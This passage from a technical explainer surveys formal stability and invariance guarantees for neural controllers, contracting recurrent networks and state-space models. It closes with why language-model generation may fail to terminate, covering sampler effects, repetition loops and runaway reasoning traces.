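which cuts off the two corners where the object is moving outward. They introduce a third variable s = p + v. In the three variables p, v and s, the hexagon is part of a cube whose sides run from −1 to 1. The real system only occupies the plane s = p + v, which cuts through the cube. They can therefore check the six faces of the cube and use the equation of the plane to exclude points that the system can't reach.

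| Face | Consequence of s = p + v | Rate of change | Computed upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | v is between −1 and 0 | v | 0 |
| v = 1 | p is between −1 and 0 | −2p − 3 | −1 |
| s = 1 | p and v are between 0 and 1 | −2p − 2v | −4/3 |

None of the three variables can rise at its upper limit. The opposite faces give 0, 1 and 4/3, so none can fall at its lower limit. The hexagon is therefore forward invariant.

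All six numbers come from evaluating one function once, at the point whose six coordinates are those of the cube's lower corner (−1, −1, −1) and upper corner (1, 1, 1). A sign check at this single point proves invariance because the point represents the whole cube rather than one state of the system, and the bounds computed from it cover every state on the boundary.

The last bound in the table is looser than necessary because interval arithmetic treats p and v as independent, although −2p − 2v is exactly −2 whenever p + v = 1. On the plane, the rate can also be written as −2s, which gives the exact value, or as a mixture of the two formulas, which gave −4/3 here. Formulas that agree on the plane can therefore produce different bounds. Harapanahalli and Coogan learned the mixture along with the network's weights and found this essential in practice.

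Training adds a penalty for every number in the list that has the wrong sign. The check takes little enough compute to run after each training step, so training can stop as soon as the region passes. No separate verifier has to search for counterexamples afterward.

### A small region for a segway

The first test is a segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. Its state is its tilt, its speed and the rate at which the tilt changes. The proof holds even if each of 11 vehicle parameters is wrong by up to 2%. Harapanahalli and Coogan compared their method with FI-ODE, a 2023 method by Huang and others. FI-ODE trains a network and then uses many sample points to check the boundary of a region defined by a Lyapunov function.

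| Method | Total time | Volume of the certified region |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting and sign check | 150 s | 0.00152 |
| FI-ODE | 2,758 s | 0.158 |

The new method was 18 times faster, and 139 of its 150 seconds went into preparing the program. But its region has about a hundredth of the volume, or roughly one fifth of the width in each of the three directions. Harapanahalli and Coogan suspect that the fixed shape is the cause, because FI-ODE could adapt its region during training. They plan to make the polytope adjustable too. So far, the comparison shows a trade of size for speed and doesn't establish that one method is better. A small region is enough if it contains every state in which the segway can start, but a strong push could move the segway outside it, where the guarantee no longer applies.

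### Fifty-six state variables

The second test is a platoon of vehicles, each with a position p and a velocity v. All vehicles use the same network, which has three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Every third vehicle is a leader that measures its own state and its distance from the neighbouring leaders, and the others measure only their state relative to their neighbours. Each vehicle's acceleration can deviate by up to 10% from the one its controller commands. Adding the variable p + v gives three lifted variables per vehicle.

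| Vehicles | State variables | Lifted variables | Setup | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 36 s | 7 s |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 64 s | 58 s |
| 16 | 32 | 48 | 128 s | 170 s |
| 22 | 44 | 66 | 264 s | 408 s |
| 28 | 56 | 84 | 478 s | 1,040 s |

When the number of state variables rose sevenfold, from 8 to 56, the total time grew by a factor of about 36, somewhat less than the factor of 49 that quadratic growth would give. A method that divides the state space into cells can't scale this way, because with ten intervals per variable it would need 10⁵⁶ cells for the largest platoon. A standard objection to invariants for controllers is that the computation required grows exponentially with dimension, and this result is the best answer to it so far.

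It is only a partial reply because the vehicles are identical, each reacts to only a few others, and the only training goal was invariance. Harapanahalli and Coogan also chose the polytope by hand and didn't run FI-ODE on the platoon. The number of uncertain parameters can increase the computation as much as the number of states can. For the segway, they split the range of each of the 11 parameters in half, which gave 2,048 combinations to check.

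### Finding the shape for a finished controller

In both the spacecraft and the platoon proofs, the controller changes during training. A regulator who has to certify a company's finished controller can't change it. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (Song, Wang and Yang, 2026) addresses this case by keeping the controller fixed and learning new coordinates.

A linear change of coordinates is enough to give invariant boxes for the object with acceleration −2p − 3v. If a = 2p + v and b = p + v, then a changes at the rate −a and b at the rate −2b. Both shrink towards zero independently, so every box around the origin in a and b is invariant. In the original coordinates, each such box is a slanted parallelogram.

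Song and colleagues replace the linear formula with an invertible network, which maps each state to exactly one point in the new coordinates and back. They fix a box in the new coordinates and train the network until the box appears invariant. A verifier must then prove that one control period takes every point in the box to a point in the box. If it succeeds, the corresponding region in the original coordinates, which can have curved sides, is an invariant.

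They report that this worked on all 45 of their test systems, while the comparison method found no invariant for any. They had adapted that method from a different problem, in which the controller may change, because they knew of no other work on the same problem. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how hard the test systems are. An invariant is useful only if it excludes the bad states and includes the states where the system is meant to operate. Song and colleagues report that the centres of their regions roughly match the preferences of experts.

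### How large an invariant can be

A certified region may be small because of the method or because of the limits of the plant. Suppose x' = 2x + u, where the controller can choose any u between −1 and 1, and x has to stay between −4 and 4. From x = 1, choosing u = −1 keeps x at 1. From x = 2, even choosing u = −1 at every step leads to 3 and then to 5, which is outside the limits. No controller can keep x within the limits if x starts outside the interval from −1 to 1. A certificate for the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 therefore covers half of the largest region that could be certified, but only an eighth of the permitted range.

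The interval from −1 to 1 is the maximal controlled invariant set, which contains every state from which some sequence of commands keeps the system within its limits forever. Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, approximate this set with two unions of boxes, one inside it and one containing it. For the inner union, they start with the whole permitted region and keep a box only if a single command takes all of it into the current union. If a box fails this test, they cut it in half, or discard it if it is already too small, and repeat until nothing changes. Some controller can then keep the system in the remaining boxes forever. For the outer union, they remove boxes from which every command leads out of the permitted region or into a box they have already removed.

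Ye and colleagues bound the next state with linear functions of the command, so that each test doesn't have to search through infinitely many commands. The result of the test can change only when one of these bounds crosses the edge of a box. These crossings divide the commands into finitely many groups, and it is enough to check one command from each.

Any learned certificate can be judged against the two unions. If the certified region is much smaller than the inner union, a better controller or certificate could cover more. No controller can keep the system safe if it starts outside the outer union. The comparison would be most useful for large systems, but it is least practical there because halving boxes takes a lot of computation when there are many variables.

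### Proofs about a model of the plant

All these certificates are proofs about equations that a real plant may not follow. The usual solution is to include the possible error in the proof, as Harapanahalli and Coogan do with the 2% and 10% deviations. The spacecraft proof includes no such error and leaves almost no room for one. If V changes by at most 1 per unit of distance in the state space, a guaranteed fall of 10⁻⁷ per step can offset an error of at most 10⁻⁷ in the predicted state. Training for a larger fall would make the proof more robust and shorten the deadline for docking.

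The model can also be obtained from data. Wooding and colleagues assume that the next state is a weighted sum of known terms, such as x₁ and sin²(x₁), with unknown weights. Their main example has six terms, and seven consecutive measurements give enough linear equations to determine all the weights exactly. This works only if the chosen terms include every one that matters and the measurements contain no noise. They suggest that existing results on noisy data could extend the method, but their proofs don't cover that case.

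Ye and colleagues model the machine with conventional equations and a neural network that represents effects the equations miss, such as friction in a worn joint. The invariant holds for this combined model, but applying it to the machine requires a proven bound on the network's prediction error. Measurements can refute a proposed bound, but without further assumptions about the machine they can't prove one for unmeasured states.

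## Recurrent networks that are contracting by construction

Each invariant so far was specific to one system and had to be found after training, or trained and checked along with the controller. One can also design a recurrent network so that an invariant exists whatever weights training produces. *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2021) describes a class of networks that are all contracting, which means that the effect of their initial hidden state decays exponentially.

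### From contraction to an invariant

Suppose the same network runs twice with the same inputs but starts from two different hidden states, a and b. The network is contracting if there are fixed numbers K > 0 and α < 1 such that after t steps the distance between the two hidden states is at most

K·αᵗ·|a − b|

for every choice of a, b and inputs.

In the simplest case, each step shrinks the distance between two hidden states by a factor of 0.9. Suppose also that, for every input, one step from the hidden state 0 leads to a state at most 1 away from 0. Then the state after any hidden state h is at most 0.9·|h| + 1 away from 0. If |h| is at most 10, this bound is too, so the ball of radius 10 around 0 is an inductive invariant. For a factor α and an input contribution of at most c, the radius is c/(1 − α), the same formula as for the box around a layer with small recurrent weights.

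The constant K allows the distance to grow before it shrinks. Manchester, Revay and Wang (2021), in *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning*, give an example with two state variables:

h₁' = 0.5h₁ + 2h₂,  h₂' = 0.

From (0, 1) this system goes to (2, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0), so the disc of radius 1 is not inductive. But the weighted sum V = h₁² + 10h₂² falls at every step, going from 10 to 4, 1 and 0.25 along this path. Every ellipse of the form V ≤ constant is therefore inductive. Proving contraction this way means finding such a weighted distance, V(h) = hᵀPh, where the matrix P determines the shape of the invariant.

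### The network and its certificate

A recurrent equilibrium network has a hidden state h, an input u, an output y and a list w of neuron outputs. Its equations are

w = σ(C₁h + D₁₁w + D₁₂u + b₁)
h' = Ah + B₁w + B₂u + b₂
y = C₂h + D₂₁w + D₂₂u + b₃,

where σ is an activation function such as ReLU or tanh. The first equation has w on both sides, so the neurons have to agree on a set of values, an equilibrium. In the acyclic version, each neuron reads only the neurons before it, and a computer can evaluate them one after another. This version already includes every deep feedforward network.

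The certificate consists of a positive definite matrix P (one for which hᵀPh is positive unless h = 0) and a diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries λᵢ. With semicolons between the rows of blocks, they must satisfy

[P, −C₁ᵀΛ; −ΛC₁, 2Λ − ΛD₁₁ − D₁₁ᵀΛ] − [A, B₁]ᵀP[A, B₁] ≻ 0,

where ≻ 0 means that the matrix on the left is positive definite.

To see why this proves contraction, compare two runs with the same inputs. Let Δh, Δw and Δv be the differences between their hidden states, their neuron outputs and the weighted sums that enter the neurons. The slope of σ lies between 0 and 1, so Δwᵢ has the same sign as Δvᵢ and is no larger, and the product Δwᵢ·(Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ) is never negative. Multiplying the matrix inequality by (Δh, Δw) from both sides gives

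V(Δh) − V(Δh') > 2·Σ λᵢ·Δwᵢ·(Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ) ≥ 0.

The weighted distance between the runs therefore falls at every step. V is a Lyapunov function for the difference between two runs, whereas the spacecraft's certificate measured progress towards one goal.

For a single unit with the rule h' = ReLU(c·h + u), P and Λ are two positive numbers p and λ, and the condition becomes

p·(2λ − p) > c²·λ².

The best choice is p = λ, which reduces the condition to c² < 1. The network that keeps half of its memory meets it. RnnVerify's toy network (c = 1) and the doubling network (c = 2) fail it, as they should.

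### Training without constraints

Ordinary training can move the weights to values for which no certificate exists. Restricting training to stable systems is difficult even in the linear case, because the average of two stable systems can be unstable. Manchester and colleagues pair the example above with its mirror image, h₁' = 0 and h₂' = 2h₁ + 0.5h₂. Both systems converge to zero, but their average multiplies the state (1, 1) by 1.25 at every step.

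Revay and colleagues avoid the problem by working backwards from the certificate. For any matrix X, the matrix XᵀX + εI with a small positive ε is positive definite. They rewrite the matrix inequality so that the weights appear in it as separate blocks, then proceed as follows for a network with n hidden values and q neurons:

1. Fill a square matrix X of size 2n + q with arbitrary numbers and compute H = XᵀX + εI.
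2. Cut H into three by three blocks, with n, q and n rows.
3. Compute E = ½(H₁₁ + H₃₃ + Y − Yᵀ), where Y is another arbitrary matrix, and set A = E⁻¹H₃₁ and B₁ = E⁻¹H₃₂.
4. Write H₂₂ as D − L − Lᵀ, with D diagonal and L strictly below the diagonal, and set Λ = D/2, C₁ = −Λ⁻¹H₂₁ and D₁₁ = Λ⁻¹L.

These steps give the acyclic version, and all other weights are free. For n = q = 1, let X have the rows (1, −1, −1), (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). Ignoring ε, H has the rows (2, −1, 1), (−1, 2, 2) and (1, 2, 6). Then E = 4 and Λ = 1, so A = 0.25, B₁ = 0.5 and C₁ = 1. With an input weight of 1 and no offsets, the network is

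h' = 0.25h + 0.5·ReLU(h + u).

The network's slope in h is never more than 0.75, so it contracts. Any other nine numbers in X would also have given a contracting network. Standard gradient descent can therefore adjust X freely, without running a verifier or correcting the weights after each step.

Training also produces the matrix P. *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (Shakib, 2025) uses P to compress a trained network to fewer hidden values. The smaller network keeps the proven contraction rate however much it is compressed, but it may be less accurate.

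### What the guarantee cost in accuracy

Revay and colleagues tested the networks on system identification, the task of learning a model of a physical system from recorded inputs and outputs. In the main benchmark, a shaker on the wing of an F-16 fighter makes the aircraft vibrate, and the model must predict the readings of three accelerometers. All the models had about 118,000 parameters.

The construction can also guarantee a bound on the gain, the largest factor by which a change in the inputs can be amplified in the outputs. For the acyclic networks, the results were:

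| Guaranteed bound on the gain | Largest gain found by attack | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| none set in advance | 91.0 | 16.2% |

Contraction alone did not reduce accuracy here. With a loose bound on the gain, or none, the contracting networks predicted slightly better than an LSTM, a widely used recurrent network with gates that control its memory. An earlier class of contracting networks had an error of 24%. Lowering the bound to 10 nearly doubled the error but made the network less sensitive to attack. An attack that changed the ordinary networks' outputs by hundreds of times its own size changed this network's output by less than 10 times its size.

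The benchmark suits contracting models because an aircraft's vibrations die out after the shaker stops. A system in which an event has a permanent effect would be a harder test.

### Norm limits and state-space models

A simpler way to get contraction is to limit the recurrent weights directly. In *Stable Recurrent Models*, Miller and Hardt (2018) trained networks of the form h' = tanh(Wh + Ux) and required the norm of W, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, to be below 1. After each training step, they reduced any stretching factor that had reached 1. Since tanh never increases distances, each network step brings two hidden states closer together. The condition is stricter than necessary. It excludes the system that takes (0, 1) to (2, 0), whose norm is above 2, although a recurrent equilibrium network can represent that system.

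A tanh network stays bounded without any such limit because its outputs always lie between −1 and 1. Manchester and colleagues point out that it can still behave chaotically within these bounds, with nearby runs separating rapidly. Contraction rules this out, so after enough steps one simulated run closely matches every other run with the same inputs.

Miller and Hardt prove that several steps of an LSTM, taken together, are contracting if the inputs are bounded and four of the weight matrices are small enough. They describe these conditions as fairly restrictive.

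State-space models use a recurrence that is linear in the hidden state. The simplest guarantee for them requires every transition matrix to have norm at most ρ, for some fixed ρ below 1. *A Learning Stability Profile for Finite-Dimensional Learning Dynamics* (2025) shows that the initial state's influence after t steps is then at most ρᵗ, and that each input's influence fades at the same rate.

Mamba, a state-space architecture for language models, satisfies a weaker condition. Each hidden value follows

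h' = a·h + b·u,  with a = exp(−k·Δ),

where k is a learned number that is never negative and Δ is a step size that the model computes from the current input. Since Δ is never negative either, a is at most 1. Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024), in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, prove from this that the distance between two runs does not grow exponentially. This isn't contraction, because a can come arbitrarily close to 1. If it takes the values 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, half of the initial difference remains forever.

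The hidden state is bounded anyway. In Halloran and colleagues' equations, b = (1 − a)·B/k, where B depends on the input, so h' is a weighted average of h and B·u/k. If B·u/k always lies in [−c, c], that interval is inductive for any step sizes.

The proof by Halloran and colleagues compares hidden states under the assumption that later inputs stay the same. This assumption doesn't hold when the model generates text, because a small difference can change the next token, and the two runs then receive different inputs. *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating* (2025) has a similar restriction, since it proves passivity only for coefficients fixed in advance as functions of time. Passivity roughly means that the system never releases more energy than it has received. A training penalty based on this theory reduced violations of a stability condition by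 about 60% but did not reliably improve the model's forecasts.

| Model | What the proof shows | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent equilibrium network | contraction | activation slopes between 0 and 1 |
| Norm-limited recurrent network | contraction | norm of W below 1, activation slopes at most 1 |
| LSTM with limited weights | contraction over several steps | bounded inputs, four small weight matrices |
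| Linear recurrence with a fixed ρ | contraction | all transition norms at most ρ < 1 |
| Mamba | no exponential growth | diagonal transitions with a ≤ 1, same later inputs |

### Do stable models forget too much?

A contracting network can't store even one bit forever. If two runs differ only in their first input, their hidden states approach each other, and eventually no continuous output function can reliably distinguish them.

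Miller and Hardt calculate how long the memory lasts. If each step shrinks distances by a factor λ and inputs add at most c, a copy of the network that sees only the last k inputs has almost the same hidden state, within ε, once

k ≥ ln(c/((1 − λ)·ε)) / ln(1/λ).

With c = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is 66 steps for λ = 0.9 and 917 for λ = 0.99. The larger λ therefore allows a longer memory, but it also increases the radius of the invariant ball from 10 to 100.

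Miller and Hardt's experiments gave mixed results. The stability limits raised an LSTM's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty, from 95.7 to 113.2 when predicting the next word, and its loss from 1.4 to 1.9 bits when predicting the next character. Simple recurrent networks lost almost no performance on any of four tasks, and LSTMs lost little or none on modelling music and labelling words in travel queries. Miller and Hardt had not retuned the training settings for the stable versions, and they suggest that weaker conditions might reduce the gap.

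They also argue that the unconstrained LSTMs made little use of long memory. These models performed about as well when given only a limited number of recent inputs. On real text, two hidden states of the character-level model moved closer together over about 80 steps, even when gradient ascent was used to search for the worst pair. Gradient ascent can miss worse pairs, so this result doesn't prove contraction and can't supply an invariant.

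*StableSSM* (2023) proves that state-space models with ordinary parameters can stably approximate only targets whose memory fades exponentially. Slower fading requires transition factors ever closer to the boundary of instability, where a small change in a weight can make the model unstable. Expressing these factors through a function that always keeps them stable allows models to approximate targets with polynomial fading, such as 1/t², too. The memory of any single model with a fixed contraction rate still fades exponentially, but larger models with slower rates can follow the polynomial curve for longer.

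Mamba provides some practical evidence against a large loss of memory. To learn from examples in a prompt, it has to carry information about them in its hidden state. Halloran and colleagues found that its successor, Mamba-2, gained 82% as much from such examples as comparable transformers did, and 132% as much after further training on instructions. For the original Mamba, this training raised the figure from 38% to 81%. These tests used short prompts, and Mamba is not strictly contracting, so they don't establish whether contracting networks lose much memory.

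A safety invariant is compatible with permanent memory. A cell that keeps its value until the network overwrites it is not contracting, but if every value written to it lies between −1 and 1, the stored value always stays in that range.

### Two contracting parts can form an unstable loop

Contraction does not guarantee that a network's outputs are safe. For example, a controller that always commands full thrust can be unsafe even though its initial state stops affecting it immediately. The invariant ball helps because a network verifier can check every output the network could give from states inside it, but someone still has to specify the safety property and run the check.

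The ball also exists only if the inputs are bounded. In a closed loop, the inputs depend on the network's own outputs. Let x be the state of a plant and h the hidden state of a controller, with

x' = 0.5x + h,  h' = 0.5h + x.

For fixed inputs, each equation halves the distance between two runs. But together they take (1, 1) to (1.5, 1.5), and after ten steps both values are about 58.

Limiting the gains can exclude this. A constant input of 1 eventually raises x to 2, so each part has a gain of 2, and a signal can grow fourfold each time it travels around the loop. The small-gain theorem guarantees stability if the product of the two gains is below 1. If both parts multiply their inputs by 0.2 instead of 1, the gains are 0.4, their product is 0.16, and each step shrinks every state to at most 0.7 times its previous size. The guaranteed bounds in the F-16 table matter because a network with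 a gain of at most 10 can safely form a loop with any plant whose gain is below 0.1.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it ignores signs. For x' = 0.5x + 0.6h and h' = 0.5h − 0.6x, the product of the gains is 1.44, but the two parts counteract each other and the state shrinks by a factor of 0.78 per step. Revay and colleagues can also build their networks to satisfy passivity, a condition that accounts for signs.

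### Giving the network only the disturbances

A second way to guarantee stability is to keep the effects of the network's own actions out of its input. Control engineers call this the Youla parameterization. It starts with a conventional controller that makes the plant contracting and a model that predicts the plant's next state. The network receives only the prediction error and adds a correction to the conventional controller's command.

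For example, take the unstable plant x' = 2x + u + d, where d is an unknown disturbance. The command u = −1.5x + q, where q is the network's output, gives x' = 0.5x + q + d. The model predicts 2x + u, so the prediction error is d, which doesn't depend on the network's output. The network therefore feeds the plant without forming a loop, and contracting systems in series are contracting. If q and d both lie between −1 and 1, x never leaves the interval from −4 to 4.

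If the true plant is x' = 2.1x + u + d, the prediction error is 0.1x + d, which depends on x, so the network is in a feedback loop again. Without the network, x is multiplied by 0.6 at each step, so a constant correction of 1 eventually raises x by 2.5 and the prediction error by 0.25. The small-gain theorem then requires the network's gain to be below 4.

Revay and colleagues demonstrated the method on a linear plant whose command had to stay between −5 and 5. They generated a random contracting network and trained only its output weights. The trained network responded strongly to small disturbances and more gently to large ones, which a linear controller cannot do. Stability holds for every disturbance, but training enforced the command limits only for the disturbances in its data.

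Pries and Ryll (2025), in *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees*, applied the same structure to a fast quadrotor. Their network, with 32 hidden values and 256 neurons, corrected a conventional flight controller's acceleration commands. They trained it entirely in simulation and flew it on a real quadrotor in strong wind. It followed a racing path more accurately than either the conventional controller alone or another established controller, which optimised its commands over a short predicted future.

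In simulation, they changed the quadrotor or pushed it while it followed 30 different paths. The table gives the average position error, excluding crashes, and the share of flights that crashed:

| Change | Conventional | Predictive | Conventional with network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% more drag | 0.74 m (7%) | 0.73 m (0%) | 0.67 m (0%) |
| 30% less mass | 0.71 m (3%) | 0.73 m (3%) | 0.59 m (0%) |
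| 30% more mass | 0.89 m (7%) | 0.78 m (10%) | 0.62 m (0%) |
| Force of 10 newtons | 0.33 m (0%) | 0.29 m (0%) | 0.22 m (0%) |
| Force of 15 newtons | 0.65 m (7%) | 0.71 m (27%) | 0.34 m (3%) |

The controller with the network took 0.58 milliseconds per command, compared with about 3 milliseconds for the predictive one.

The quadrotor crashed in one of the 30 flights under the largest force, about twice its weight, despite the stability guarantee. The proof assumes that the conventional controller makes the quadrotor contracting, but with that controller alone the quadrotor crashed twice under the same force. The proof for the basic case also assumes an exact model of the quadrotor. Pries and Ryll note that a wrong model restores the loop and that the network's gain must then be bounded, for which they refer to other work. Ruling out crashes would also require proving that the quadrotor never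 reaches a state from which its motors are too weak to recover. That proof needs an invariant for the quadrotor and the network together.

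## Text generation as a loop that may not stop

A language model, unlike a flight controller, is supposed to stop by itself. It does so by producing an end token, which signals to the surrounding software that the text is complete. The requirement that every text eventually ends is a liveness property. Whether it holds depends on both the network and the sampler, the rule that picks each token from the network's probabilities.

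### The prefix as the state

A language model can be viewed as a transition system whose state is the prefix. The prefix grows by one token at each step, whereas a recurrent network's hidden state always has the same size.

The prefix is the complete state only if the software carries nothing else from one step to the next. Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, also study generators that pass along k private bits, such as a random seed that the text doesn't reveal. They prove that a generator without private bits can approximate such a system, but may need about 2ᵏ times as much computation.

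Transformers, the networks behind most language models, combine information from earlier tokens through attention, a weighted average of vectors, one per token. The weights depend on a query that the network computes from the latest token. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) rewrites this average as a recurrence that reads the tokens one at a time and updates a running result. That result is valid only for one query, so the recurrence has to start again from the first token when the next token brings a new query, and the running result can't replace the prefix as a state of fixed size.

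A real model has a limited window, the number of tokens it can read at once. If the software drops the oldest token whenever the window is full, the system has finitely many states. Termination is then decidable in principle if the sampler always picks the most probable token, as is the safety of a network with finite precision. But a window of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ full windows, too many for any computer to search. Agarwal and colleagues point out that if a verifier can only query the model, the number of queries it needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the length of the texts.

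### What an invariant over prefixes would have to say

An inductive invariant for a language model is a set of prefixes. It must contain every permitted prompt, and if it contains a prefix, it must also contain that prefix followed by any token the sampler could pick.

The last layer of a language model, the softmax, gives every token a probability above zero. Full sampling picks each token with exactly that probability, so any text can follow any prompt, and the smallest invariant contains every possible continuation. If any of these continuations is bad, the safety property is false. A useful invariant therefore has to rely on a sampler that excludes some tokens, or on a separate program that checks prefixes.

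A proof about one forward pass doesn't extend to the whole text. Suppose a verifier proves that the most probable next token is harmless for every prompt in some set. Once that token is appended, the new prefix may lie outside the set, and the proof then doesn't cover the next step. For a recurrent network, a verifier can check whether every hidden state in a box leads to a state in the same box. In text generation, each step lengthens the prefix, so a proof for all time has to cover prefixes of every length up to the context window.

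A bound on the probability of each token gives a weaker guarantee for the whole text as the text gets longer. If the chance of generating a forbidden token is at most 1 in 10,000 after every prefix, the chance that one appears somewhere in 10,000 tokens can still be 63%.

### When a text ends with probability one

Let pₜ be the probability of the end token at step t if the text has not ended before. The chance that the text continues past n tokens is

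(1 − p₁)·(1 − p₂)· … ·(1 − pₙ).

If pₜ is always at least c, this is at most (1 − c)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero. If pₜ itself shrinks, the result depends on how fast:

| End-token probability at step t | Chance of passing n tokens | For n = 1,000 | Chance of never ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999ⁿ | 36.8% | 0 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 1/(n + 1) | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1/(t + 1)² | (n + 2)/(2(n + 1)) | 50.05% | 1/2 |

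In the second row, the text ends with probability one, but its average length is infinite because very long texts remain too likely. In the third row, half of all runs never end, even though the end token is possible at every step.

In *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) call a model tight if the text it generates ends with probability one. Let pₜ be the probability of ending at step t, averaged over all prefixes of the right length. They prove that a model is tight if and only if some pₜ equals 1 or the sum p₁ + p₂ + … is infinite. Averaging over all those prefixes usually takes too much computation, so in practice one looks for a lower bound on the ending probability after each prefix that depends only on t and has an infinite sum.

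One of their examples is a recurrent network whose hidden state starts at 0 and rises by 1 at each step. The probability of the end token is 1/(eᵗ + 1), which shrinks so fast that 30% of runs never end. If the hidden state stays bounded, the token scores are bounded too, so the softmax gives the end token at least some fixed probability c > 0 at every step. An invariant that bounds the hidden state, such as the ball for a contracting network, therefore also proves that generation ends with probability one under full sampling.

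Du and colleagues prove that every transformer with a fixed number of layers is tight. The token vectors come from a bounded region, and a weighted average of them stays in the smallest convex set containing that region, however long the text is. The other operations in each layer are continuous, so they also keep the values bounded, which again gives a fixed c.

The guarantee can be very weak in practice. If all scores lie between −10 and 10 and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the proof gives only c ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. Texts could then average up to 24 trillion tokens, which would take more than 7,000 years to generate at 100 tokens per second.

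### Samplers that exclude the end token

Most software doesn't use full sampling, because very improbable tokens often spoil the text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Top-k sampling draws from only the k most probable tokens, and top-p (or nucleus) sampling draws from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9.

In *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved that any of these samplers can turn a tight model into one that never stops. They constructed a network that always ranks the end token last. Under full sampling, its texts end with probability one, but a sampler that leaves out even the lowest-ranked token never picks the end token.

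They also measured how often this happened in models of the time. Small recurrent networks completed sentences from Wikipedia, with a limit of 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training sequence. Under greedy decoding, a simple tanh network reached the limit in 12.4% of cases and an LSTM in 1.5%. With full sampling, the text always ended before the limit. The smallest version of GPT-2, a transformer from 2019, reached a limit of 500 tokens in 37.9% of cases under greedy decoding.

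The first remedy is to keep the end token among the candidates at every step. Generation then stops with probability one, but this doesn't help greedy decoding, which considers only one candidate. The second remedy changes the network so that the probability of continuing is multiplied by at most 1 − ε at each step. With ε = 0.001, the end token has more than half of the probability by step 693, so even greedy decoding picks it. The probability of continuing plays the same role as the decreasing quantity in Floyd's termination proofs.

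With ε = 0.001, no text from either recurrent network reached the limit of 1,500 tokens. With ε = 0.0001, the deadline is about 6,900 tokens, and a few texts reached the limit. For GPT-2, the share of texts that reached the limit fell from 37.9% to zero, but perplexity rose from 20.9 to 27.3. The deadline is the same for every text, so allowing 30,000 tokens for a hard problem would require an ε of about 0.00002.

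### How a repetition becomes permanent

A model that fails to stop is most often repeating itself. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, study when a model can still leave a repetition that has already begun. While the repetition continues, the text is determined, so one can compute the probability of each further token and multiply these probabilities to get the chance that the loop continues.

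Suppose a repeated phrase has ten tokens, and the network gives each of them a probability of 0.99 when its turn comes. Under full sampling, the chance of completing another copy is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so the model produces 9 or 10 more copies on average before it deviates. With top-p sampling and a threshold of 0.9, each repeated token reaches the threshold alone, so the sampler discards all others and another copy is certain. Chen and Wang call such a position locked.

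Repeating a text also makes further repetition more likely. Chen and Wang gave eleven open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, sentences and other short texts repeated up to 200 times. With a threshold of 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the texts were locked throughout the last ten repetitions, while none were locked under full sampling.

If generation is permanently locked into repeating a phrase, the states in the loop form an inductive invariant that excludes the end token, which proves that the text never ends. This proof can be short if the software keeps only a window of recent tokens, because the same few windows recur once the window contains only copies of the phrase. For a phrase of ten tokens, it is enough to check that the sampler can choose only the next token of the phrase in each of ten consecutive windows.

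Many samplers subtract a penalty from the scores of tokens that have already appeared. If the penalty has an upper limit, a loop can remain locked. For example, a maximum penalty of 3 only raises the probability needed for a guaranteed lock from 0.9 to 0.9945. If the penalty grows without limit and tokens that haven't appeared keep some minimum probability, the model must eventually leave the loop.

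Chen and Wang found that the repetition penalty in DRY, a widely used sampler, is limited in lists and structured data. The penalty grows exponentially with the length of the repeated passage, but to protect formatting, the count restarts at every line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. Lists and structured data contain many of these characters, so the counted passages stay short. Adding a new penalty based on how often the same continuation has occurred reduced the number of loops that ran to the length limit from 150 to 0 in 1,800 generations.

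But a model that leaves a loop may still not finish its text. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports that a strong repetition penalty made one model run to the length limit in 22 of 30 attempts at a programming task, with increasingly broken code. Code has to repeat many of its tokens, and the penalty pushed the model away from them.

### Runaway output in reasoning models

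Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them more chances to get stuck. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) tested seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on six sets of programming tasks. Each model could produce about 32,000 tokens per task. For several combinations of model and task set, more than half of the runs reached this limit before the answer began. A detector for exact repetition found a loop in 94% of these failed runs.

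All these runs used greedy decoding, which makes loops more likely. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) varied the temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are chosen. On competition mathematics, all the open reasoning models they tested looped at low temperature and looped less as the temperature rose. At temperature zero, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 30% of its answers, compared with 4% for the larger model whose answers it had been trained to imitate.

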